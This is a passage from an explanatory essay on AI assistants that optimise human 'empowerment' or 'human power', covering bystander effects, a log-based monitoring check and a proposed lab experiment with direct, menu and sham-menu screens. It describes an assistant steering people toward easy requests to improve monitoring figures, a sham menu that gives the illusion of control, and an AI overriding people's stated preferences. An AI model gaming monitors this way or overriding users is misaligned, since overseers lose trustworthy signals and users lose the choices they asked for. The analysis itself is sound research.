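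The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts where people had to fetch a key before reaching their goal. An assistant that cared only about the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 and didn't change significantly in the rest.

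The joint goal significantly reduced the user's reward and raised the bystander's, though the paper gives no average size for either change. It counted both people equally, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that facts can't settle whether it should. Someone who buys an assistant may not want one that gives strangers equal weight, and the assistant would also need to know what every stranger nearby is able to do. A rule that only forbade the assistant to push a bystander below some level might reduce the user's reward less, but they didn't test one.

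### A check from interaction logs

An operator who can't calculate anyone's power directly might still be able to tell whether it is shrinking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using their second lower bound on goal revelation, the one based on two averages from a system's logs, as a check. If people get what they were after in a share p of sessions, and a typical session satisfies K of the N goals on the list, the chance of satisfying a goal by accident is q = K/N, and the outcomes reveal at least

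p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

bits about what people wanted. If people's goals make no difference to what happens, p equals q and the result is zero.

Suppose a travel company's assistant has 20 goals on its list.

| Sessions that succeed | Goals a typical session satisfies | Guaranteed bits |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 1.49 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 6 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 2 | 0 |

A fall from 1.49 to 0.74 bits would be a reason to investigate. But the check also flags the third row, where people succeed as often as before and the assistant has started booking everyone a hotel, a car and two museum tickets as well. Some customers might like the extras, but the check detects only that the result now depends less on what each of them asked for.

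The operator also has to know which goal each person was pursuing, which usually means asking or guessing. The formula assumes that all goals are equally common. Real logs can be reweighted to fit, except for goals that nobody pursues any more. If customers learn that the assistant can't arrange refunds and stop asking for them, the success rate rises even though the customers have less power. The operator could detect this with a regular survey of what people have given up trying to do, but not from the logs.

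Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the check for monitoring and warn against using it to train a system, because the system would then learn to improve the figures. An assistant could improve them by steering people towards requests that are easy to fulfil.

### A test in which the accounts disagree

Human power has had less testing than empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's August 2026 paper works through small examples and leaves large-scale estimation and empirical validation to a companion paper. Their theory does make predictions that an ordinary laboratory could check with a game like the one Munuera and colleagues used.

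Suppose a session has 60 rounds. In each round, the participant privately sees a target, one of eight pictures, and earns ten cents if that picture then appears on the screen. In a stable session, the target is a sunflower in 90% of rounds. In a changing session, this is true for the first 40 rounds, and after that all eight pictures are equally likely. Before the session starts, an AI has to choose one of three screens and can't change it later:

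- The direct screen always shows the sunflower.
- The menu lets the participant pick any of the eight pictures, but so quickly that they get the right one only 80% of the time.
- The sham menu lets them pick one of eight coloured frames, and the sunflower appears inside it.

| | Direct screen | Menu | Sham menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wins, stable session | 54 | 48 | 54 |
| Expected wins, changing session | 38.5 | 48 | 38.5 |
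| Empowerment in bits, counting frames | 0 | 1.72 | 3 |
| Human power in bits, ζ = 2 | 0 | 2.36 | 0 |

The figures for human power count each picture as a goal and omit discounting, and both measures extend one round ahead. The researchers would publish these decisions before the first session and measure the 80% in practice rounds.

The AIs should now behave differently. An AI that maximises empowerment chooses the sham menu. One that maximises human power, even softly, almost always chooses the menu. A third AI learns a utility function from earlier sessions, 10% of which were changing sessions. It expects about 52 wins from the direct screen and 48 from the menu, so it chooses the direct screen, or the sham menu if it has learned from its training data that people enjoy clicking.

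To find out which AI serves people better, the researchers would vary how often the real sessions change. If one in ten changes, as in the training data, the utility AI wins more money for its participants. The human-power AI does better only if more than 39% of sessions change. A fair trial would also include a utility AI whose training data matched the real frequency. If 60% of sessions changed, this AI would also choose the menu, and human power would have no advantage over it. On this test, the structural account can beat a learned utility only by protecting people when the training data have the wrong frequency. That might be valuable, but its supporters should say beforehand how wrong they expect the frequency to be.

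The sham menu tests whether human power tracks what people value. After trying all three screens in stable sessions, participants could bid part of their earnings to choose the next one. If they value human power, they should bid something for the real menu but no more for the sham menu than for the direct screen. The direct screen earns 12.5% more than the menu, less than the 17% at which Munuera's participants were indifferent, so a small majority might well prefer the menu. But if people bid as much for coloured frames as for real control, which the experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggests is possible, human power doesn't measure what they are paying for.

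Shortening the time limit would test whether the AI behaves well. If the shorter limit means participants get the right picture only 40% of the time, the menu still scores 0.36 bits and the direct screen scores 0. The human-power AI would keep choosing the menu, and in a stable session its participants would win 24 times instead of 54. It would switch to the direct screen only if their accuracy fell below about 35%. If people who have tried both screens keep asking for the direct one and the AI keeps giving them the menu, it is not behaving well, at least with ζ = 2.
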